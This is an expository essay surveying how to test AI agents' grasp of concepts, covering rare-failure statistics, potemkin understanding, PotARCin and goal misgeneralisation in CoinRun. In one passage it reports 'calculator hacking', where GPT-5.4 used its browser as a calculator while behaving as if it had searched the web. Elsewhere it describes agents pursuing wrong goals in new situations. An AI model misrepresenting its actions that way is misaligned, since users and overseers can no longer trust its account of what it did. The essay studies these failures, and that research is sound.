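These limits are the same however many questions the domain contains, even if there are infinitely many, as long as the tester draws each question independently from the domain's distribution.

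A tester can choose the ceiling by deciding how many questions the agent should get through without a ridiculous answer. For a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions, (1 − p)^100 must be at least 0.95, so p can be at most about 0.0005. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 5,840 clean tests. With both levels at 95 per cent, the tester needs about 58 clean tests for each question in the run.

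Checking the passing grade takes far fewer questions. If an agent averages 0.9 over 1,000 questions, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true average is at least 0.875. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, as a rule of thumb, 1,000 questions to check the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. They estimate that having a person assess an answer costs $5 to $50. At $10 each, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developers retrain the agent or the questions change. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this cost prohibitive. It would be less of a problem in Minetest, where a script can record whether the agent stacked two pickaxes. At one test a second, 5,840 tests take less than 100 minutes.

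The limit of 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate, and using it as a best estimate can mislead a tester even though it seems cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from a screening programme for rare disorders. About 13,000 newborns had correctly tested negative when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.00023, and a rate of 0.00023 gives her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues combined the earlier results with other information about the test and estimated the rate at 0.00007, which makes her chance 5.3 per cent, about three times as high.

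A tester who wants to predict how often an agent will fail should use whatever is known about similar agents. But when the tests have produced no failures, the prediction depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After ten clean tests, some common ways of representing "no prior opinion" put the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate close to zero, and another puts it at 24 per cent.

### Letting a procedure stand in for many questions

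Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to reduce the number of tests by asking the agent to explain its answers. The explanation has to be an unambiguous procedure, such as code, an equation or a lookup in a particular table. The tester works out which questions the procedure applies to and what it would score on them, and credits the agent with that score on all of them. The tester can then concentrate the random tests on the remaining questions.

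In the paper's example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent states its procedure for multiplying. If that procedure is correct, any ridiculous answers must come from the literature half, so the failure rate for the whole domain is half the rate for literature. If n literature questions produce no ridiculous answers, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole domain is 1.5/n instead of 3/n. A ceiling of 0.0005 then requires about 2,920 such questions instead of 5,840. If the agent's procedures covered 99 per cent of the domain, fewer than 60 would be enough.

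The method depends on two assumptions: that the agent used the procedure it stated, and that it would apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that both are optimistic, especially the second. They include a conversation from November 2023 in which ChatGPT put three events in the wrong order and gave an explanation that sounded convincing but didn't support its answer. The second assumption also fails for an agent that can explain a concept but misapplies it, as language models sometimes do.

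The tester could check the second assumption by drawing multiplication questions at random and comparing the agent's answers with the procedure's. But n matching answers would only show that the agent departs from the procedure less than about 3/n of the time, so the tester would still have to run the tests that the explanation was meant to replace. A better solution is to build the agent so that it has to run the code it states. Neither option works for Ruiz's agent, which cannot state a procedure because it only presses keys and moves a mouse.

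### The guarantee depends on the distribution

If the tester draws situations from ordinary play, and bronze pickaxes never occur in ordinary play, the bound doesn't apply to bronze pickaxes at all. Now suppose they make up one case in 100,000, and the agent tries to stack them every time. Its chance of a clean record is (1 − 0.00001)^n:

| Random tests | Chance that the agent passes them all |
|---|---|
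| 1,000 | 99% |
| 5,840 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

The bound is still correct, because this agent's failure rate is 0.00001, about one-fiftieth of the 0.0005 ceiling. By Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, the agent could count as understanding tools while getting every bronze pickaxe wrong.

The tester can choose a different distribution. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow it to reflect how important or difficult questions are, as well as how common. If the six materials are equally likely, 17 tests have a 95 per cent chance of including bronze. But to set those probabilities, the tester has to realise that material might matter, so the distribution can omit the same things as a list of aspects and instances. Leyton-Brown and Shoham raise a similar concern about questions so obvious that nobody thinks to include them. They aren't sure how serious it is, since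 an agent without basic knowledge should eventually fail harder questions too.

Even a balanced sample gives weaker guarantees for each tool than for tools overall. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article about drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If an agent passes 10,000 tests spread equally over 24 tools, each tool gets about 417 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent overall, but 0.7 per cent for a single tool such as the bronze pickaxe. For 95 per cent confidence in all 24 limits at once, each tool's limit rises to about 1.5 per cent.

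*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses cases that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car. If each random test has probability ε of including the case, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to have at least a 1 − η chance of meeting it. If bronze pickaxes appear in one test in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of meeting one, as in the table.

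Srivastava also proves a limit on how well any method can estimate the failure rate in use from m random tests. If the case has probability δ in use, and failures there are certain for one possible agent and impossible for another, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δ/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If half the pickaxes in use are bronze, the formula gives an error of at least 11 percentage points after 10,000 tests. This assumes that the two agents behave identically on everything else, so the other tests cannot reveal which one the tester has. A tester with good reason to think that agents treat bronze like steel could get a smaller error.

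Drawing tests from real use is one way to reduce the mismatch between the two. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements that were bad to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

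Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although they did better for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

One forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The forecast was 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so the environment had to be realistic as well as the questions. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

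Real traffic doesn't solve the problem of very rare cases either. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10 per cent, by the same calculation as for bronze pickaxes.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

A pass or a failure gives little information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question and used these probabilities to forecast failures they hadn't yet seen.

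One forecasting method converts each question's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score in a set tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extends it to predict how risky the riskiest question in a much larger set would be.

The test sets had 100 to 1,000 questions, and the larger sets had 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. With 900 test questions and 90,000 in the larger set, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were that close. However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. Jones and colleagues also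 assume that the small and large sets come from the same distribution.

Measuring how likely an agent is to fail on a single question can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness in its choice of words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

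To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures, because they checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which would contain only about one failure at a rate of one in 10,000.

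Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, addressed this by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then corrected for the change as Angell and colleagues did. With GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they needed 128 samples per estimate after training. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 per cent of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about three billion attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event.

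Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to make extra copies of unfinished responses that seem to be heading towards the failure and to drop some of the others. They give each response a weight and adjust it so that the final estimate is correct on average. A poor choice of which responses to copy makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

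Importance sampling and weighted ensembles estimate how often an agent fails on an input that the tester has already chosen. They would help with an agent that stacks bronze pickaxes once in a million attempts, but not with finding one that always stacks them and rarely encounters one. The failure rate can also vary greatly with the wording of the input. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts. The highest estimate among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question was 19 per cent.

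*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies failures that come from rare inputs, which is closer to the bronze pickaxe problem. It uses very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and estimates how often a random input would make a particular word or symbol the model's top choice. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

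Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Another method avoided zeros by recombining parts of the model's internal activations, but it tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, five steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in 100,000. This method was less biased in most of their comparisons, but it relies on an approximate model of which activations are normal. They argue that the best method depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm would be worse. An estimate of zero is particularly risky for a tester worried about missed failures. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, but a search that finds nothing provides no such limit.

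## Why a short exam works for people and may fail for machines

Random tests can put an upper bound on how often an agent fails, but they don't show which rule it is following. 1,000 passes are consistent with the concept and with every rival rule that differs from it only on cases outside the sample. Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone could train an agent.

### Rules that fit the same evidence

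Nelson Goodman described one version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain time and green, or not examined before then and blue. Until that time, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue", which predicts that the first emerald examined afterwards will be blue.

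Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say what is wrong with predicting them. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's answer was that we generalise with the words we have used to generalise in the past. This may explain what people do, but it gives a tester little reason to expect the same from an agent that learned from images.

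Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about arithmetic. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always meant "quus" by "plus", since all your past sums fit both operations, and that you should therefore have answered 5.

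Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asked whether any fact about you makes it true that you meant "plus". Pointing to the answers you would give to new sums doesn't help, because you would get some wrong, and those mistakes would then count as part of the rule you were following.

Ruiz's agent might have learned "do not stack iron things" instead of "do not stack tools". With either rule, it would refuse to stack iron pickaxes, iron shovels and iron axes. An agent that learned from coloured icons might easily pick up the iron rule, so the rule isn't artificial like "grue". Two bronze pickaxes would expose it, because the agent would stack them, and so would two iron ingots, which the agent would wrongly keep apart. An agent that passed both tests could still have learned some other wrong rule. Kripke's problem also arises when the agent fails. If it stacks bronze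 pickaxes once, it may have misapplied the right rule, or its rule may have an exception for bronze.

### Keystone sets

Teachers face the same logical problem and still trust short exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this is reasonable. People could misunderstand a concept in a vast number of ways, but they do so in only a few predictable ones. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example will reveal the mistake.

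Their formal version starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is then a minimal subset of X such that

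if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept gets every question in S right. Here is how this could work for stacking, if people only ever had the first three rules:

| Rule | Two iron pickaxes | Two copper ingots | Two bronze pickaxes | Two iron ingots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools do not stack (correct) | Refuse | Stack | Refuse | Stack |
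| Everything stacks | Stack | Stack | Stack | Stack |
| Nothing stacks | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Iron things do not stack | Refuse | Stack | Stack | Refuse |

The iron pickaxes and copper ingots form a keystone set for people, because a person who makes either of the two human mistakes fails one of these tests. An agent with the fourth rule passes both but gets the other two cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

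It follows from the definition that keystone sets for people are valid tests for language models when F_l = F_h, where F_l is the set of interpretations that models might have and F_h is the set that people might have. This condition is stronger than necessary, because an exam would still work if models had misunderstandings that people don't, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on the exam. Showing that an exam is invalid for models therefore requires finding models that pass it and still get the concept wrong, not just finding that models and people make different mistakes.

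Psychologists who design tests have a related requirement, measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, makes this a condition for comparing people's scores with those of language models. Researchers can check it by fitting the same statistical model to both sets of answers and comparing the results. The check covers only the questions in the test, so it couldn't reveal the agent in the fourth row if the test contained only the first two columns.

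### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins in real models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme has alternating rhymes. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

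For a more systematic test, they gave seven models 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. For each concept, the models then had to classify examples, generate a new example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate isn't directly comparable with the other two, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, so doubling makes a rate of 1 correspond to guessing. About 28 per cent of the classification answers were therefore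 wrong, compared with 40 per cent for generation and editing.

The doubling has confused at least one reader. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling inflates the results, and gives halved figures of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only 0.28 is right, because the other two rates were not doubled. For example, two models have a potemkin rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples, with a standard error of zero, which means they failed every time rather than half the time.

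The post mainly objects that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, because students can memorise one without being able to apply it. I think this is right, and the problem is probably worse for language models, which have read many definitions of these concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times.

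They therefore tried larger keystone sets, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Enlarging the keystone set improved the results only modestly. Ten correct answers out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance on each question would meet it only 35 per cent of the time. But if the models were following a few definite wrong rules, the extra keystone questions should have screened out many of those models, and the rest should have done much better. The small improvement suggests that the models were applying the concepts unreliably, or that their wrong rules had scattered exceptions, like the class of 25 rules for tools.

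Recognising a correct definition is no safer as a keystone than producing one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models judged definitions of software terms, including some definitions that the researchers had falsified. All the models accepted 69 of the falsified definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. In some of these cases, part of the definition was missing, and the reasoning models overlooked the gap because they had filled it in from their own knowledge.

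The three tasks also measure more than the concept. In one game-theory task, the models had to build a three-by-three game in which every payoff was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake building the game. For psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The right answers were the majority views of three psychologists, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

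### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails after giving a correct definition may have a consistent but wrong interpretation, like the agent that keeps iron things apart, or it may have no consistent interpretation. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to generate examples and non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own examples fitted the concept.

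The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, or 0.22 after doubling. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Such contradictions don't fit the formal framework, which represents each interpretation as a function with one answer for each string. If a model accepts an example in one conversation and rejects it in another, no single function describes the model, and it isn't clear what F_l contains.

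The second experiment applied the same idea to MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and produce a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded both versions without being told which was which. Its grades conflicted with the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time, a doubled rate of 0.62.

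Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The true rate could be higher because a model may also accept its own wrong answers.

I don't think the figure is a lower bound, for several reasons:

- A wrong answer or grade can come from a slip, such as an arithmetic mistake, even if the model understands the concept.
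- The model wrote the questions, and some may be ambiguous, so that an answer is right on one reading and wrong on another.
- The grading instructions told the model to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct", including the reasoning. A strict grader might reject a right answer because of a small flaw in the explanation.
- When the model tried to write a subtly wrong answer, it may have produced one that was still right. Accepting this answer would be the correct grade, but the procedure would count it as a potemkin.
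- Doubling makes sense for comparison with guessing, but at most 31 per cent of the grades can be evidence of misunderstanding.

The results also give some reason to doubt that the two tests measure the same thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models that contradicted themselves most in the first test, but it had the lowest rate in the second. o3-mini showed the reverse, with a doubled rate of 0.03 in the first test and 0.66 in the second. The LessWrong post notes this pattern among reasoning models but doesn't explain it. The strict grading instructions might be part of the reason, since a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to find fault.

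In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) accept that a model can explain a concept without being able to apply it. They object to the word "potemkin" because it implies a facade with nothing behind it, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and notice that its poem broke it. They argue that people who can explain something can usually also do it, and vice versa, while a language model may use separate mechanisms for each. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the size of the answer and another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one.

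If this is right, a correct explanation is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person, and a failure is also weaker evidence that the ability is missing. The gap between explaining and doing also varies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models answer direct questions about what people think with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap was large on one benchmark and much smaller on another. On a third, one model did 7.3 percentage points better at applying the knowledge than at answering direct questions. Further training or help in the prompt closed part of the gap.

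### Would people do any better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose the examples to show such mistakes. In the LessWrong post, the author also regrets that the comparison is missing, but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

Research on other tasks suggests that people's abilities are less consistent than the argument for short exams assumes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. Changing a single word could greatly change both groups' accuracy, even when the two versions seemed to require the same knowledge. People's success on one version therefore did not reliably predict their success on the other.

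Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that should be easy for anyone, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote four versions of each question and gave each version to the models repeatedly. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but these models got all four versions right four times in a row for only 80 to 92 per cent of the questions.

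People made mistakes on these questions too. Four people each tried the original version of every question and were right 91 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed any question that more than one of the four got wrong. If people made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't random, so this isn't a prediction, but it shows why a high standard of consistency needs a human comparison before anyone can conclude that models misunderstand in ways people don't.

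*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) directly compared models' mistakes with students' recorded answers to 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. The models were small or are now old, and the result may partly reflect that some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

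LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, come closer to comparing the misunderstandings themselves. They collected wrong answers from people and machines to the ARC grid puzzles, which have the same format as ConceptARC. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept any altered program that produced exactly that answer. They found such programs for about half of the people's wrong answers and about half of the machines'.

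The programs suggest that both groups tend to oversimplify and to adopt rules that fit only some of the examples. This partly supports the idea that F_l resembles F_h, at least for these puzzles. But the other half of the wrong answers have no such explanation, and machines might differ from people there.

Their data also shows that people rarely go wrong in Goodman's way. Of the human attempts that the programs could reproduce, only 1.7 per cent matched a rule that fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. Another 20.9 per cent matched a rule that fits only some of the examples, and most of the rest matched rules that fit none. A careful solver could therefore have caught most of these mistakes by checking the rule against the examples.

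### PotARCin: five ways to use a rule

The models in the potemkin experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the approach to five newer models and to the ARC puzzles. The concept in each puzzle is its rule, and the usual test is to apply that rule to one new grid. PotARCin instead has five tasks:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
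- **Classification:** decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, getting all five right.
- **Constrained generation:** make a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing it too much.
- **Inversion:** given the grid after the change, find one that could have come before it.

A program checks all the answers, so the results don't depend on a model's grades or a panel's opinions. On 400 public puzzles, the models did much worse when they had to pass all five tasks than on the usual test:

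| Model | Usual test | All five tasks | All five, if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The drop is between 25 and 52 percentage points. Much of it is expected, since a model that passes each of five tasks most of the time will pass all five less often. The last column shows the product of each model's five pass rates, and every model passed all five more often than that. The ranking is more informative. Kimi scored lowest on the usual test, but on the full set it scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax and about the same as Claude.

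Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, because models may have trained on the public ones. The models passed the usual test on 17 to 64 per cent of these, and all five tasks on only 1 to 8 per cent.

They report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program and then gave a wrong answer in another task, the program agreed with that answer only 21 per cent of the time on the public puzzles. But this figure is low almost by definition, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. (The 21 per cent can include programs that passed the original examples but weren't right in general, and answers that broke some other requirement.) What matters is how often a model with a correct program gives a wrong answer at all. We can work this out from the counts that Beger and colleagues provide, pooling the five models, and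 compare it with the earlier experiment:

| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classification | Generation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancoridis and colleagues | 28% | 40% | Not tested |
| PotARCin, public puzzles | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| PotARCin, new puzzles | 19% | 40% | 30% |

The tasks are too different for the table to show whether models have improved. But it shows that the gap still exists in newer models, even with a more demanding keystone. Writing a working program for a rule the model has just worked out is much harder to do from memory than defining a haiku.

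The gap may also exist because the models had to work out the rule again for each task. Each task took place in a new conversation, which included the same examples but not the program the model had written. A person who had worked out the rule once would remember it. A model that wrote a correct program in one conversation and failed a task in the next may have inferred a different rule, rather than failed to apply one it knew. The models' results did vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

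Beger and colleagues tested whether five different tasks reveal more than one task repeated five times, using 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five repeats of a single task. The difference is statistically significant, but it almost disappeared when they left out constrained generation (15.0 against 14.4 per cent). Most of what the five tasks revealed on these puzzles seems to have been unreliability that repetition would also have found.

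Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) show in *ConceptARC at Scale* how much a test can reveal just by using several grids for each puzzle. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids. The best of the open-weight models they tried got 63 per cent of the grids right but solved all ten for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

PotARCin has no proper human comparison either. Beger and colleagues showed each new puzzle to at least one other member of the team, usually two or three, and kept it if anyone solved it. They checked only the usual test this way, so we don't know how many people would pass all five tasks. They also ran most of the models at a low reasoning setting to save money. This probably matters, because Claude's score on the public puzzles fell from 38 to 22 per cent when they turned its reasoning off.

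Goodman's problem affects the puzzles too, since a few examples can never fully determine a rule. In one puzzle, every example has three columns, and the colour of each row depends on which column contains a grey cell. An earlier set of programs extended this rule to wider grids by dividing them into three regions. This version fits all the examples, but a solver has little reason to guess it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on broader versions like this one, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent. They therefore used versions that stay close to the examples, but acknowledge that a pair they mark as wrong may still fit another reasonable rule.

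This may help explain which wrong pairs the models accepted most often. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the wrong grids that people had made, either by mistake while trying to solve the puzzle or deliberately as plausible errors. They accepted only 0 to 23 per cent of the grids that came from damaged programs. Some of the human answers may follow a rule that fits the examples. Others may follow a wrong rule that models also tend to use. In the second case, the models would share a human misunderstanding, which is the condition under which an exam designed for people should work.

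## Wrong rules that trained agents learn

However many tests an agent passes, its results fit infinitely many rules besides the intended one, including artificial ones like "grue", but a tester only has to worry about rules that training can produce. The best evidence about these rules comes from agents that did well on familiar tests and then went wrong when researchers changed one thing.

### The agent that ran past the coin

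CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

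The agents became good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies. They had learned something like "go right", which earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

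A few levels with the coin in the middle would have revealed this before anyone relied on the agent, but the tester would have had to read the score carefully, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent hits it by accident. A better test would put the coin where an agent heading right wouldn't touch it.

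The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different wrong rule from the same levels. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

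The same researchers produced the effect in three other games:

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse looks for cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| The mouse looks for a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| The agent collects keys and gets a reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

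In each case, a tester could have designed a test that revealed the wrong rule by asking what else was usually true when the agent earned its reward. The agent with the keys had a nearly correct rule, because it needed keys to open chests. But it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed its inventory.

### Training that produced the intended rule

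A small change in training is sometimes enough to prevent agents from learning the wrong rule. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

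Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and made the region larger from one experiment to the next. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer reliable. So no fixed amount of variety in training is enough for every concept.

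Grid puzzles show a similar effect. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on their new ConceptARC puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3 per cent, more than any of the much larger language models they tested. They suspect that the network had learned partial rules or shortcuts from the three examples.

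An agent may also correct its rule after training. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

The training data is therefore a good place for a tester to look for rival rules. If Ruiz's agent had only held steel pickaxes, "steel things do not stack" would be a serious candidate. The CoinRun results suggest that this rule would be much less likely if the agent had also held a few bronze ones, though they don't show how many it would take.

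### Colour, shape or something else

The yellow gem result suggests that agents go by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this explanation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a confound in the original test. The game shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent received it, which made line objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. After they redrew the objects and simplified the mazes, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

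The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and which levels it trains on. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, which a preference for yellow can't explain.

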